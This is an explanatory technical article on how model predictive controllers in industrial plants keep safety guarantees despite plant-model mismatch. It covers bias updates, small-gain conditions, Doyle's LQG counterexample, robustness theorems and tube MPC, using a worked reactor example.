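# What industrial control learned about guaranteeing safety with a wrong plant model

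## What does a safety guarantee promise when the plant model is wrong?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps refineries, chemical works and power stations at chosen temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. Since the 1970s, computers have controlled many of these plants by predicting their behaviour with a mathematical model and choosing actions based on the predictions. No such model is exact. Control theorists can still prove that a controller will keep the plant within its limits, but only as long as the gap between plant and model stays within a stated bound. The same problem now arises for robots and software agents that plan with neural networks.

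### Plant, model and feedback

The plant is the real system under control, such as a reactor, a distillation column, or a robot with its surroundings. Its inputs are what a controller can adjust, typically valve openings, pump speeds and heater power. Its outputs are the quantities the operators care about and can usually measure. Disturbances are influences on the outputs that the controller cannot adjust, such as a colder feed. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control, for students, as the active use of inputs to counteract disturbances so that the outputs stay close to their desired values, or setpoints.

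A feedback controller measures the output and uses it to correct the input. Feedforward control instead computes the input from a model and a measured disturbance, without checking the resulting output. Feedback generally tolerates model errors much better, and only feedback can stabilise an unstable process.

A small reactor will serve as the example throughout. Let x be the deviation of its temperature from normal, in degrees, and u the heating (or, if negative, the cooling) relative to normal. One minute later the deviation is

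x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5u + w

When the reactor is left alone, its temperature deviation shrinks by a tenth every minute. If the operator adds one unit of heating and leaves it on, the temperature rises by half a degree in the first minute and by five degrees eventually. That final change, including its sign, is the gain. The term w covers whatever the rest of the equation misses. The limits are x ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 5. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that most industrial predictive controllers use linear models of this form, with matrices in place of 0.9 and 0.5.

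### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to optimise a sequence of future actions, applies the first, measures the result, and repeats. By 1999, vendors had told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,600 applications, the largest with 603 outputs and 283 inputs. In each cycle, the controller must estimate the current state of the process and predict where it is heading, choose the steady state it should reach, and calculate the best way to get it there.

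Suppose the thermometer reads 8 and the target is the limit itself, x = 10, because the reactor is more profitable when it is hotter.

1. The controller reads the measurement, checks that sensor and heater are working, and predicts. With no extra heating the next value would be 7.2.
2. It computes the resting point. Holding x at 10 takes u = 2, if w is zero.
3. It searches for a route. The fastest one within the limits is u = 5, then 2.54, then 2 from there on, with predicted temperatures of 9.7, 10 and 10.
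4. It sends only the first input, u = 5, to the heater.
5. A minute later it measures again. The feed was warmer than usual, w was 0.4, and the thermometer reads 10.1. The controller throws away the rest of the old plan and computes a new one from 10.1, which starts with u = 1.82.

(A commercial controller would move more gradually, since its objective usually penalizes abrupt moves.) The new measurement corrected the plan, but the reactor was over its limit for a minute.

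How much that matters depends on the kind of limit. The optimiser may never plan to cross a hard limit, but it may cross a soft one at a penalty. All the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed allowed hard limits on inputs, which a controller can always respect because it chooses the inputs. Output limits were mostly soft, because a large disturbance can push a temperature over its limit whatever the controller does, and an optimiser with a hard limit then has no acceptable plan. Most commercial controllers of the time therefore did not attempt to guarantee hard limits on outputs, which is the guarantee theorists most like to prove.

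### Why plants run at their limits

An MPC controller seldom moves a valve directly. About every minute, it sends setpoints to simple feedback loops, each of which acts about every second to hold one flow, pressure, temperature or level at its setpoint. An economic optimiser may sit above MPC and calculate the most profitable steady operating point, hourly for one unit or daily for the whole site. Skogestad recommends that each layer respond four to ten times more slowly than the one below, so that the lower layer has settled before it receives new setpoints. The optimiser is often missing. Skogestad writes that in industry, people usually do the economic optimisation by hand, or engineers build it into the control logic.

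More feed and more heat generally mean more product, until something reaches a limit. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint as a limit at which the plant should operate to make the most money, given current prices and disturbances. In one example, a gas well feeds a separator, and the limit on production is sometimes the feed valve, sometimes the lowest pressure the reservoir can stand (170 bar), and sometimes the top speed of a compressor. Skogestad switches between these constraints using ordinary feedback loops and a few selectors that pick the smallest of several signals, and calls it a myth among academics that this requires model predictive control (MPC).

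The most profitable operating point can lie on several limits at once. In a simulated example in *ARRTOC* (2023), it lies where three active constraints meet, and disturbances make it hard to stay there without crossing one.

Qin and Badgwell recount that the engineers who published the first MPC applications in the 1970s saw little benefit in a steadier temperature itself. The profit comes from moving the setpoint closer to the limit once the temperature is steady. Running near the limit also makes model error dangerous, because inputs that are optimal for the model need not be optimal or even permissible for the plant. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) singles out the case where the optimum lies near a constraint that the model predicts inaccurately. A reactor can run safely at x = 3 with a model that is too inaccurate for the more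 profitable operation at x = 10.

### Three ways for a model to be wrong

Engineers call any difference between the plant's response and the model's prediction plant-model mismatch. The mildest form is a wrong parameter. If the real heater adds 0.6 degrees per unit in the first minute instead of 0.5, then w = 0.1u, and because u is at most 5 in size, the error is at most 0.5 degrees per step. That looks small, but it changes the gain from 5 to 6, and *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) treats a wrong gain as the mismatch that harms MPC performance most. It simulates a column whose pipe to the condenser has deteriorated.

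Missing dynamics are worse than a wrong parameter. Suppose the heat reaches the thermometer one minute late, but the model has no delay. The error is now half the difference between the previous and present inputs, so a swing from full heating to full cooling produces an error of 5 degrees, ten times the earlier figure. No choice of the two coefficients removes it. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (Ladnik, 2026) separates the two cases because re-fitting corrects a wrong parameter but not a wrong model structure.

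A model that was once good can also become wrong as the plant changes, which is called drift. In *Autocovariance-Based Model Mismatch Diagnosis for MPC with State Estimation*, Simkoff, Wang and colleagues name corrosion, fouling and the slow deactivation of catalysts as causes. They add that updating a model is costly, so plants generally re-identify it (rebuild it from fresh plant data) only after control has become severely worse. One simulation of drift, in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020), lowers a constant that sets the reaction rate by about 14%. At any one moment drift may look like a wrong parameter, but it can make an error bound that was true in January false by June, even if nobody has changed the controller.

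### The form of the guarantee

All of these errors, and outside disturbances too, end up in w. One assumption can therefore cover them: an error bound, the set of one-step prediction errors that the guarantee assumes the plant will never exceed. For the reactor the set could be every w between −d and d. The guarantee then reads:

*If the controller has an acceptable plan at the start, and |w| ≤ d at every step, then x ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 5 at every step.*

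*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) contains a theorem of this kind for nonlinear plants. The theorem first establishes recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimiser can find an acceptable plan now, it will find one at every later step. It also establishes that the real plant meets its constraints at all times, for every disturbance in the assumed set. The proof also requires the plans to end in a region that no permitted disturbance can push the plant out of. Controllers of this family leave room for the errors in advance, often by keeping the real state within a "tube" around the planned path.

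The reactor shows why d can't be arbitrarily large. At x = 10, full cooling brings the next value to 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, plus w, so the temperature stays within the limit for errors up to 3.5. If w stays at 4, the temperature climbs towards 15 even with full cooling, and no algorithm can keep it below 10. So 3.5 is the largest error bound for which anyone could prove that this reactor stays within the limit. A controller that plans to sit at 10 without any margin tolerates far less, because any positive error pushes the temperature over the limit.

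The same reasoning rules out guarantees against unbounded errors. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, very large ones are very rare but still possible, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) concludes that recursive feasibility then generally cannot be guaranteed. The paper therefore assumes that disturbances stay in a bounded set, which makes the proof possible but does not limit the disturbances in the real plant. Whether the real errors stay inside the set depends on pumps, catalysts and weather, and the plant's records can only show whether past errors did. If an error falls outside the set, the theorem no longer guarantees that the limit will hold, although it may.

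Most plants run without a theorem that guarantees safety when the model is wrong. Only one of the control products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed took estimates of model error from the user and tuned itself for the worst case. With the others, engineers varied the model's gain and dynamics in simulation and checked whether the controller still worked. Even very thorough simulation usually can't cover every scenario, as Qin and Badgwell acknowledge.

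### Stability, limits and the safety of the plant

People use the word "safe" for at least three properties. Stability means, roughly, that the plant settles after a disturbance and doesn't swing ever more widely. A stable plant can still violate its limits, as when the reactor rests steadily at x = 12, with u = 2.4. Constraint satisfaction means that the limits hold, whether or not the plant settles, so a temperature that cycles forever between 5 and 9 is acceptable. The two properties can conflict. Some plants respond to a change of input by first moving the wrong way, and Qin and Badgwell warn that enforcing a hard output limit on these plants can make the whole loop unstable.

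Neither of these establishes that the whole plant is safe. A proof about x ≤ 10 covers only the limits somebody wrote down, and it normally assumes that the measurements are correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount. Most of the surveyed MPC products detected a sensor fault only when the sensor failed outright, and they generally missed drift while the readings still looked normal. If the reactor's thermometer reads four degrees low, the controller can report 10 for weeks while the vessel is at 14. The plant model doesn't include a burst pipe at all. For such cases, plants have protection layers, such as automatic trips and relief valves, that work whether or not the controller does.

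### Models that a machine has learned

A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows from an agent's actions. It condenses the agent's past observations into an internal vector, the latent state, and predicts how a given action will change that vector. It often also predicts the next observation, a reward or a safety cost. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the uses of these models into three kinds. First, an agent can plan with the model by comparing sequences of actions before it acts, and some systems do this with MPC as described above. Second, developers can use experience simulated by the model to train a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. The finished policy may never use the model again, but it can keep the model's mistakes. Third, developers can check a proposed action or policy by using the model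 to simulate what it would lead to.

Planning uses the same loop as the reactor, but with a latent state. The reactor's x is a temperature, so an engineer can write down x ≤ 10 and measure w with a thermometer. A latent state usually has no such direct meaning. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in the one variable that decides which action is safe. They also argue that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, partly because an optimiser tends to select actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path because of the prediction.

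## How much model error can feedback absorb?

A controller can reach its setpoint with a badly wrong model if it measures the result of each move and corrects for the error. Early industrial MPC used a simple correction called the bias update. The controller subtracts its prediction from the latest measurement and adds the difference, the bias, to all its future predictions, leaving the model unchanged.

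### The bias update, step by step

Suppose the plant settles completely between moves. Let G be its true gain, Gm the gain in the model and r the setpoint. At rest the output is y = G·u + d, where d is a constant disturbance, while the model predicts Gm·u. The bias is therefore y − Gm·u. The controller chooses the next input u⁺ so that the corrected prediction equals the setpoint:

Gm·u⁺ + (y − Gm·u) = r, so u⁺ = u + (r − y)/Gm

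The output then changes by G times the change in input. If e = r − y is the error before the move, the error after it is

e⁺ = (1 − G/Gm)·e

The disturbance d has dropped out, so the update removes a constant disturbance along with the gain error.

The reactor's model has a gain of 5. The table starts the reactor at its normal temperature, with a setpoint 5 degrees higher.

| True gain G | Multiplier 1 − G/Gm | Temperature after one, two and three moves |
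|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.0, 4.8, 4.96 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 6.0, 4.8, 5.04 |
| 11 | −1.2 | 11.0, −2.2, 13.6 |
| −1 | 1.2 | −1.0, −2.2, −3.6 |

When the true gain is 20% above or below the model's, each move leaves a fifth of the previous error, so the error soon becomes negligible. Without the update, a reactor with a gain of 6 would have stayed at 6 degrees. But the update doesn't guarantee that the reactor stays within its limits. With a setpoint of 10 degrees, the first move would take the reactor to 12, two degrees over the limit, and it would stay there until the next move.

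If the true gain is more than twice the model's, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, and the swings grow. If the model has the wrong sign for the gain, the controller keeps adding heat to a reactor that gets colder when heated, until the heater reaches its limit. The sign of a gain can reverse on real plants, for instance when yield rises with temperature up to a peak and then falls.

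Smaller moves can stop the swings from growing. If the controller makes only a fraction λ of each calculated move, the multiplier becomes 1 − λG/Gm. With G = 11 and half-size moves, it is −0.1, and the error shrinks quickly. If G/Gm is positive, a small enough λ will always make the error shrink. If G/Gm is negative, the multiplier is above 1 for every λ, so smaller moves only slow the divergence. Smaller moves also slow the correction when the model was already good enough. With G = 4, half-size moves leave 60% of the error each time, while full moves leave 20%.

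### The small-gain condition

Real controllers don't wait for the plant to settle. The reactor takes 44 minutes to come within 1% of its resting temperature, and MPC acts about every minute, so errors in the model's dynamics matter too. Engineers treat them one frequency at a time, from slow drifts to fast oscillations. Let ℓ(ω) be the largest relative error of the model at frequency ω. Let T(ω) be how strongly, according to the model, the controlled output follows a setpoint that oscillates at that frequency: 1 if it follows fully, near 0 if it hardly moves. If the loop is stable with the model in place of the plant, it is also stable on every plant whose error stays within ℓ, as long as

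|T(ω)| · ℓ(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

This is the small-gain condition, which requires any signal the model error feeds into the loop to come back weaker after one trip around it. T must stay below 5 where the model may be 20% wrong, and below 1 where it may be 100% wrong.

The bias update makes T equal to 1 for lasting changes, since the output ends up at the setpoint. The error in the steady gain must then stay below 100%, which puts G between 0 and 2Gm, as in the table. This condition can be too strict for a single known plant. A true gain of 2.2Gm, an error of 120%, violates it, although that loop would converge with smaller moves. But an engineer who knows only that the error may reach 120% must also allow for a gain of −0.2Gm, and no move size works for both signs of the gain.

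A missing delay shows how the condition limits the controller's speed. If the model omits a one-minute delay in the plant, the relative error is negligible for slow changes but reaches 100% for oscillations with a period of six minutes. The controller must respond weakly to most oscillations faster than that. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, point out that the error of any model exceeds 100% at some frequency, because for fast enough changes engineers no longer know even the plant's structure. Every model therefore limits how fast a controller can safely act on it.

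A slower controller is therefore the general remedy, just as smaller moves were for the settled reactor. According to a textbook chapter on InformIT, a designer with an imperfect model can still choose a tuning that assures stability, but only if the process is stable by itself. An unstable plant needs prompt action, so a controller that is too slow will fail to stabilize it.

### Doyle's counterexample

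Theorists proved that one form of optimal control, the linear-quadratic regulator, is robust without any such tuning. It minimises a quadratic cost on the model and computes its input from the plant's complete state. It stays stable even if the real input has only slightly more than half its assumed effect, or many times that effect. Most plants don't measure every state, so LQG control adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that uses the model to estimate the missing states from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none", showed that the regulator's guarantee doesn't carry over to LQG control.

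The proof is an example with two states, one input and one measurement. Let m be the real effect of the input divided by its effect in the model. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/c

where c is always above 16 and grows with the weight the designer puts on performance and with the assumed process noise. No choice of these two settings lets the plant tolerate an input that is 6.25% too strong. With both set to 60, c is 100 and an excess of 1% is enough to destabilise the loop. The cause is that the filter uses the model's input gain to estimate the states, so an error in the gain corrupts the estimates on which the regulator acts.

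Doyle notes that control engineers often regarded these changes, assuming more noise and penalizing control action less, as ways to make a design less sensitive. In the example they make it more sensitive. Doyle concludes that engineers have to test the margins of each design, though one counterexample doesn't show that LQG designs are usually fragile. MPC designs need the same testing, because linear MPC with a quadratic cost and a Kalman filter is closely related to LQG whenever no constraint is active. A stability proof that assumes a fully measured state does not carry over to a controller that must estimate the state.

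### Why some plants magnify small errors

A plant with several inputs and outputs can be very sensitive even when it is stable. Skogestad and colleagues simulate a distillation column that splits a half-and-half mixture into a top product with 99% of the lighter component and a bottom product with 1%. The controller adjusts the reflux (liquid it returns to the top) and the boilup (vapour it sends up from the bottom). At rest, the deviations from normal in the model are

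top = 0.878 · reflux − 0.864 · boilup
bottom = 1.082 · reflux − 1.096 · boilup

Reflux and boilup have almost exactly opposite effects. Raising reflux while lowering boilup changes how much product leaves at each end, which moves both compositions strongly in the same direction, with a gain of 1.97. Raising both inputs together makes both products only slightly purer, with a gain of 0.0139. The ratio of the largest gain to the smallest, here 141.7, is the condition number, and engineers call a plant with a high ratio ill-conditioned.

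Now suppose the controller should raise the top composition by 1 and leave the bottom unchanged. Inverting the model gives an increase of 39.9 in reflux and 39.4 in boilup, two large changes that nearly cancel. If the reflux changes by 20% more than commanded and the boilup by 20% less, the actual increases are 47.9 and 31.5. Their difference, which the column amplifies most, is then 16.4 instead of 0.5. Without further correction, the compositions would change by about 15 and 17 instead of 1 and 0.

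In the simulation, feedback eventually brings the two compositions to 1 and 0, but both first climb to about 6. The model predicted a smooth approach with a time constant of 1.4 minutes. The loop remains stable and would have done so with roughly twice the assumed error, so an engineer who checked only stability would have approved this controller.

Slowing the inverting controller down doesn't help enough. Skogestad and colleagues compute a worst-case index that must stay below 1 if the column is to meet its performance target for every permitted input error. The inverting controller scores 5.8, or 3.3 at its best speed. Two separate feedback loops, one for each composition, score 1.7. They are hardly sensitive to the input errors, but they respond slowly in the weak direction, with a time constant of 30 minutes. Skogestad and colleagues also optimised a controller for the worst case. It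 compensates only partly for the column's directions and almost meets the target, with a score of 1.06.

The most effective change was to the inputs, with the controller setting the flow of top product directly and a level loop setting the reflux. The inverting design then works well despite 20% errors in both inputs, though the calculation ignores the lag of the level loop. The column is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but the sensitive quantity now depends on one small input change, so a 20% error in that change has little effect. Where an error enters matters more here than its size. With the original inputs, the same 20% error at the column's outputs would have given the inverting controller an index of 0.96, within the target.

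This model is deliberately crude. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988) uses a more realistic one that includes the column's nonlinearity and its changing liquid and vapour contents. Because of input errors, the paper also rejects a controller that cancels the interaction between the two loops at steady state. It finds that simple feedback loops are insensitive to mismatch.

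Errors in the model's gains can do even more damage than errors in the inputs. Skogestad and Morari's *Implications of Large RGA Elements on Control Performance* uses the relative gain, which is the ratio of an input's effect on an output when the other loops are open to its effect when they hold their outputs perfectly. Large values mean that the plant is very sensitive to independent errors in its gains. For the column above, the value is about 35. If the true value of the first gain is 0.852 and the model has 0.878, an error of 3%, the column's response in the weak direction has the opposite sign from the model's. A controller that inverts the model and removes lasting errors then diverges, however small its moves. Physical laws tie the four gains of a real column together, so they rarely change independently, but an engineer who fits each gain separately to noisy data can easily make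 such an error. Commercial MPC avoids full inversion, for example by penalising large moves or giving up on the least important outputs.

### What theorists have proved for MPC

The simplest kind of MPC treats its model as exact. Theorists call it nominal MPC, and they call its tolerance for small errors inherent robustness. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the main argument. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. If the model is exact, the controller can keep the rest of its old plan after each step and add one move at the end, so V falls by at least the cost of the step it has just taken. If the model is slightly wrong, the plant lands slightly beside the predicted state. The cost of the same plan from there is only slightly different, which gives

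V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|) + σ(|w|)

Here w is the error, and α and σ are functions that start at zero and increase. The decrease α outweighs the error term σ far from the target but may not near it, so the plant ends up in a region around the target that shrinks as the error shrinks.

*Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) lists the usual assumptions. The model and costs are continuous, the inputs have limits, and every state or input away from the target has a cost. The plan must end in a region around the target where a simple known control law would keep lowering the cost. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the controller tolerates all errors up to some δ above zero. As the journal version makes clear, the theorem gives no value for δ, so an engineer can't compare it with the errors of a real plant. The theorem also leaves out limits on the state, such as x ≤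 10 for the reactor. Kuntz and Rawlings explain that nominal MPC with such limits cannot guarantee that an acceptable plan will still exist after an unexpected error.

For some controllers, no such δ exists. In 2004 Grimm and colleagues published examples of MPC that is stable when the model is exact but has no robustness, and Rawlings describes similar examples by Andrew Teel, a control theorist, in which arbitrarily small disturbances destabilise the loop. In the examples of Grimm and colleagues, the optimal cost V jumps between neighbouring states. The best plan can change completely there, and a tiny disturbance at each step may be enough to keep returning the plant to the side where it has to start again. Grimm and colleagues also proved that MPC with a continuous V always has some robustness. Later work showed that MPC can be robust even when V jumps, if the final region has the form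 described above and only the inputs have hard limits.

Inherent robustness guarantees only that the plant comes near its target. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that the controller brings the plant exactly to the target if the target remains a point of rest whatever the model error, the costs are quadratic, the plant's equations have continuous derivatives, and the mismatch is small enough. Again the theorem gives no bound on the mismatch. A wrong heater gain meets the first condition if the reactor needs no extra heating at its target, because the error 0.1u is zero when u is zero, but a warmer feed doesn't meet it. The continuous derivatives matter, since Kuntz and Rawlings give an example without them in which the plant only comes near the target, though the cost in that example isn't quadratic either.

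If the plant is simple enough, the margin can be calculated directly, as Kuntz and Rawlings do for a storage tank with the model x⁺ = x + u and the true behaviour x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u. With their costs and a two-step plan, MPC applies u = −0.6x, with the size of u limited to 1. The tank reaches its target for every θ between −1 and 7/3, which means any true gain from just above zero to 3.3 times the model's. This matches the earlier rule for smaller moves, with λ = 0.6. Above that range, the level keeps swinging but stays bounded because the input is limited. If the true gain has the wrong sign, the level grows without bound. The real margin can therefore be very wide even when the general theorem gives no number.

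### Reaching the setpoint exactly

Most plants don't meet the condition that the steady state stays fixed. Offset-free MPC handles this by generalising the bias update. It adds a constant disturbance to the model and estimates it from the differences between measured and predicted outputs. It then recalculates the steady input and state that would meet the setpoint, and steers the plant towards them. If the loop settles, it does so at the setpoint, because any remaining offset would keep the controller moving the input.

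Whether it settles is a separate question. According to Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, researchers had generally assumed stability for more than twenty years without a general proof for nonlinear plants. They give a proof that requires quadratic costs, equations with continuous derivatives, a reliable estimator of the state and disturbance, and a sufficiently small mismatch between model and plant, though they give no general figure for how small. The setpoint and disturbances must also become nearly constant, or some offset remains.

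The proof also requires the resting point to lie strictly inside the output limits, which are soft, and this conflicts with profitable operation. If the reactor's target were exactly x = 10, a small overshoot would incur a penalty proportional to its size, while the decrease in the cost function that the proof relies on is proportional to the square of the distance from the target. Close to the limit the penalty is larger, so the proof fails. The theorem therefore applies only to a reactor that rests somewhat below its limit, and even then it does not guarantee that the temperature never crosses 10 on the way.

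### Bounds with numbers

*Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) derives an explicit bound on the error in a model's parameters below which nominal MPC remains stable. The proof requires that the model has the right structure, that the error doesn't move the target, that there are no outside disturbances or limits on the state, and that the input limits are inactive at the target. A longer horizon is better with an exact model, but a wrong model's prediction errors accumulate along the plan, which is a reason not to plan too far ahead. An engineer can use the bound to pick a rough first horizon and then tune it.

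In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) remove the penalty for long horizons from the bound itself. They measure mismatch as the prediction error relative to the combined size of the state and input, so the model must be exact at the target. They also assume quadratic costs, a limit on how fast nearby predictions diverge, and a model that the controller can bring to rest at a cost proportional to the squared distance from the target. They again leave out state limits. The plan then brings the state close to the target, so its later steps add little cost and errors in them do little harm. The resulting bound holds for every horizon long enough to stabilise the model, including an infinite one. In their example, discounting future costs by 5% per step removes almost half the margin but reduces the effect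 of accumulated errors by more, so the tolerated mismatch grows.

In the inverted pendulum example, the only model error comes from approximating the equations of motion numerically, and it is about 1.5 parts in a million. With that error, the new bound guarantees stability for every horizon of 45 steps or more, while the earlier bound of Liu and colleagues guarantees it only for a narrow range of horizons. Moldenhauer and colleagues say that their bounds may still be fairly conservative. An engineer whose model has the heater gain wrong by 20% can calculate the new bound, but the pendulum example gives little reason to expect the bound to cover an error that large.

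## How does a controller leave room for errors it cannot predict?

Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues point out that ordinary MPC can have arbitrarily little robustness, or none, when the state has hard limits, a case the theorems on inherent robustness leave out. A controller that must keep the state within these limits despite prediction errors therefore has to allow for the errors in its plan. Constraint tightening does this by planning against stricter limits than the real ones, so that the errors stay within the difference. How much stricter the limits must be depends on the error bound and on how fast feedback removes an error.

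### How far the reactor can stray from its plan

Suppose the reactor's engineers accept |w| ≤ 1 as the error bound, based on plant tests and operating records. Half of this bound covers outside disturbances, such as a warm feed, and the rest covers a heater that is stronger or weaker than modeled by up to 0.1 degrees per unit.

Let z be the temperature in the plan, which assumes that w is zero, and v the planned input:

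z⁺ = 0.9z + 0.5v

The gap between reality and plan is e = x − z. If the controller applies the planned inputs unchanged, the gap follows e⁺ = 0.9e + w. If an error of w = 1 degree recurs every minute, the gap grows to 1, 1.9, then 2.71 degrees and approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A plan that allowed for this would have to stay at or below the normal temperature (z ≤ 0), so the errors would use up the whole margin. In a storage tank, whose level doesn't settle by itself, the gap would grow without limit.

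MPC doesn't follow its plan blindly, of course, since it measures and replans every minute. But if the plan ignores these future corrections, it has to leave room for errors that the controller would in fact have removed. Tube MPC therefore includes a simple correction in the plan:

u = v − 0.8(x − z)

The gap now follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If it is at most 2 degrees in either direction now, it will be at most 1 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later. The range from −2 to 2 is called the invariant error set, because no permitted error can push the gap out of it. The band of 2 degrees on either side of the plan is called the tube. To keep the real temperature at or below 10, the plan must keep z ≤ 8. The correction may need up to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of heating or cooling, so the plan must also keep |v| ≤ 3.4.

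In the worst case, the planned temperature stays at 8 degrees with v = 1.6, and w is 1 every minute. The actual temperature rises to 9, 9.5 and 9.75, approaching 10, while the correction gradually reduces the heating to zero. Without the correction, the temperature would reach 10.71 in the third minute.

A correction of −1.8 would cancel each error within a minute. The tube would shrink to 1 degree and the reactor could run at 9, but the controller would have to keep 1.8 units of heating or cooling in reserve. A strong correction also works less well when the model leaves something out. For example, if the heat arrives a minute late, the swings after a disturbance shrink by about 37% per minute with a correction of −0.8 but by only 5% with −1.8.

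For a plant with several states, matrices A, B and K replace 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8. If W is the set of permitted errors, the invariant error set is

S = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. Each term is what remains of an error one minute older. Engineers rarely need S itself. For each limit they need only the worst value of the sum, which they can calculate before the controller starts. They can also stop after a few terms and enlarge the result slightly to cover the rest.

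The margins can be large. *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) gives an example with two states, allowing errors of up to 0.5 in each, against limits of 1.85 and 2. Although Raković and Mayne optimise the correction to keep the tube small, by their figures it still takes up half of the room below each state limit and 37% of the input range. However, each step requires a standard optimisation that is only marginally more complex than that of ordinary MPC.

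### Tightening step by step

Errors take time to accumulate, so a prediction for the next minute needs less room than one for ten minutes ahead. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, use this in a controller whose limits become stricter along the plan. Each plan starts from the latest measurement. For the reactor the limits would be:

| Minutes ahead | Largest gap without correction | Largest gap with correction | Limit on planned temperature | Limit on size of planned input |
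|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 3.40 |

The limit of 9 for the next minute contains no excess caution. Under this error bound, any controller that aimed higher could exceed 10.

In *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005), Mayne, Seron and Raković instead keep the limits the same at every step (8 and 3.4 for the reactor) and let the optimiser start the plan at any point z₀ whose tube contains the measured temperature. Zanon and Gros prove in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations* (2021) that every plan this controller accepts corresponds to one that the step-by-step controller accepts, but the reverse is not always true. In their example, the step-by-step controller begins with the full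 input of −1, which the constant limits rule out. In most cases the two controllers compute the same input.

### Why an acceptable plan always remains

A plan covers a finite time, say ten minutes, so it could meet every limit and still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. The plan must therefore end in a terminal set, a region where a simple known rule keeps the planned state within the tightened limits forever. For the reactor, the range −8 ≤ z ≤ 8 works with the rule v = 0, because the planned temperature z then moves a tenth of the way to zero every minute. An unstable plant needs a rule that actively corrects the state, and usually a smaller region.

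Suppose the controller has an acceptable plan with constant limits, meaning that the measured x is within 2 degrees of z₀, every planned temperature is at most 8, every planned input is at most 3.4 in size, and the last planned temperature is in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies u = v₀ − 0.8(x − z₀). The planned part is at most 3.4 and the correction at most 1.6, so |u| ≤ 5.
2. The gap becomes 0.5e + w, which is at most 2. The new temperature is therefore within 2 degrees of z₁, and because z₁ ≤ 8, it is at most 10.
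3. Remove the first step of the old plan. The rest starts at z₁ and still meets the tightened limits.
4. Add one step at the end, with v = 0. The planned temperature was in the terminal set and stays there.
5. The result is an acceptable plan for the next minute. The optimiser may find a better one, but at least this one exists, and the argument starts again from step 1.

This is called recursive feasibility. The argument is nearly the same with step-by-step limits, except that the old plan must be adjusted for the latest error. Suppose the plan has a temperature of 8.5 degrees two minutes ahead, the highest the table allows, and an error then raises the temperature by 1 degree. A minute later, that point in the plan is one minute ahead. Half the error will remain by then, so the adjusted temperature is 9 degrees, which is exactly the limit for one minute ahead.

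The proof uses the error bound only in step 2. It also assumes that the optimiser finishes in time, and the tube must be wider if the measurement isn't exact. Even then, the plant may not settle exactly at its target. Chisci and colleagues prove that the state converges to the invariant error set around it, which for the reactor means within 2 degrees.

### What a false error bound does to the guarantee

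Suppose the heater's effect is off by up to 0.25 degrees per unit instead of 0.1. At full power, the error can reach 1.25 degrees, and adding the disturbances brings the maximum |w| to 1.75. The tube formula now gives 1.75/0.5 = 3.5 degrees, but the reserve is only 2 degrees. Step 2 of the proof fails, so the guarantee no longer holds, now or at any later minute.

The temperature may still stay within its limit. If the heater is always stronger than the model by 0.25, and d is the outside disturbance, the gap follows

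e⁺ = 0.3e + 0.25v + d

With |e| ≤ 2, |v| ≤ 3.4 and |d| ≤ 0.5, the next gap is at most 0.6 + 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.95 degrees, so it still stays within the old tube. The general formula is too cautious here because it allows for the largest heater error at every moment, but the correction turns the heating down when the reactor is too hot, which also shrinks the heater's error. If the heater is weaker by 0.25, however, the gap can reach 2.75 degrees when the planned cooling is strong, which is outside the tube.

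A steady disturbance of 1.75, say from a much warmer feed, takes the reactor over its limit. If the plan has the reactor resting at 8, the temperature rises to 9.75 and then to 10.63. The optimiser now has no acceptable plan, because every starting point within 2 degrees of 10.63 is above 8. If the controller kept the old plan and its correction, the temperature would settle at 11.5. Full cooling would instead bring it down to 8.8 within a minute. The equipment can handle errors this large, but the engineers designed the controller for smaller ones, so they also need a rule for minutes when the optimiser finds no plan, and protection that doesn't depend on the error bound.

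The controller can check the bound every minute by comparing the new temperature with 0.9x + 0.5u, but it detects a violation only after the error has occurred. If the engineers had assumed 1.75 from the start, the plan would have had to keep z ≤ 6.5 and |v| ≤ 2.2. Every extra degree of margin reduces production, which is one reason plants seldom use these methods.

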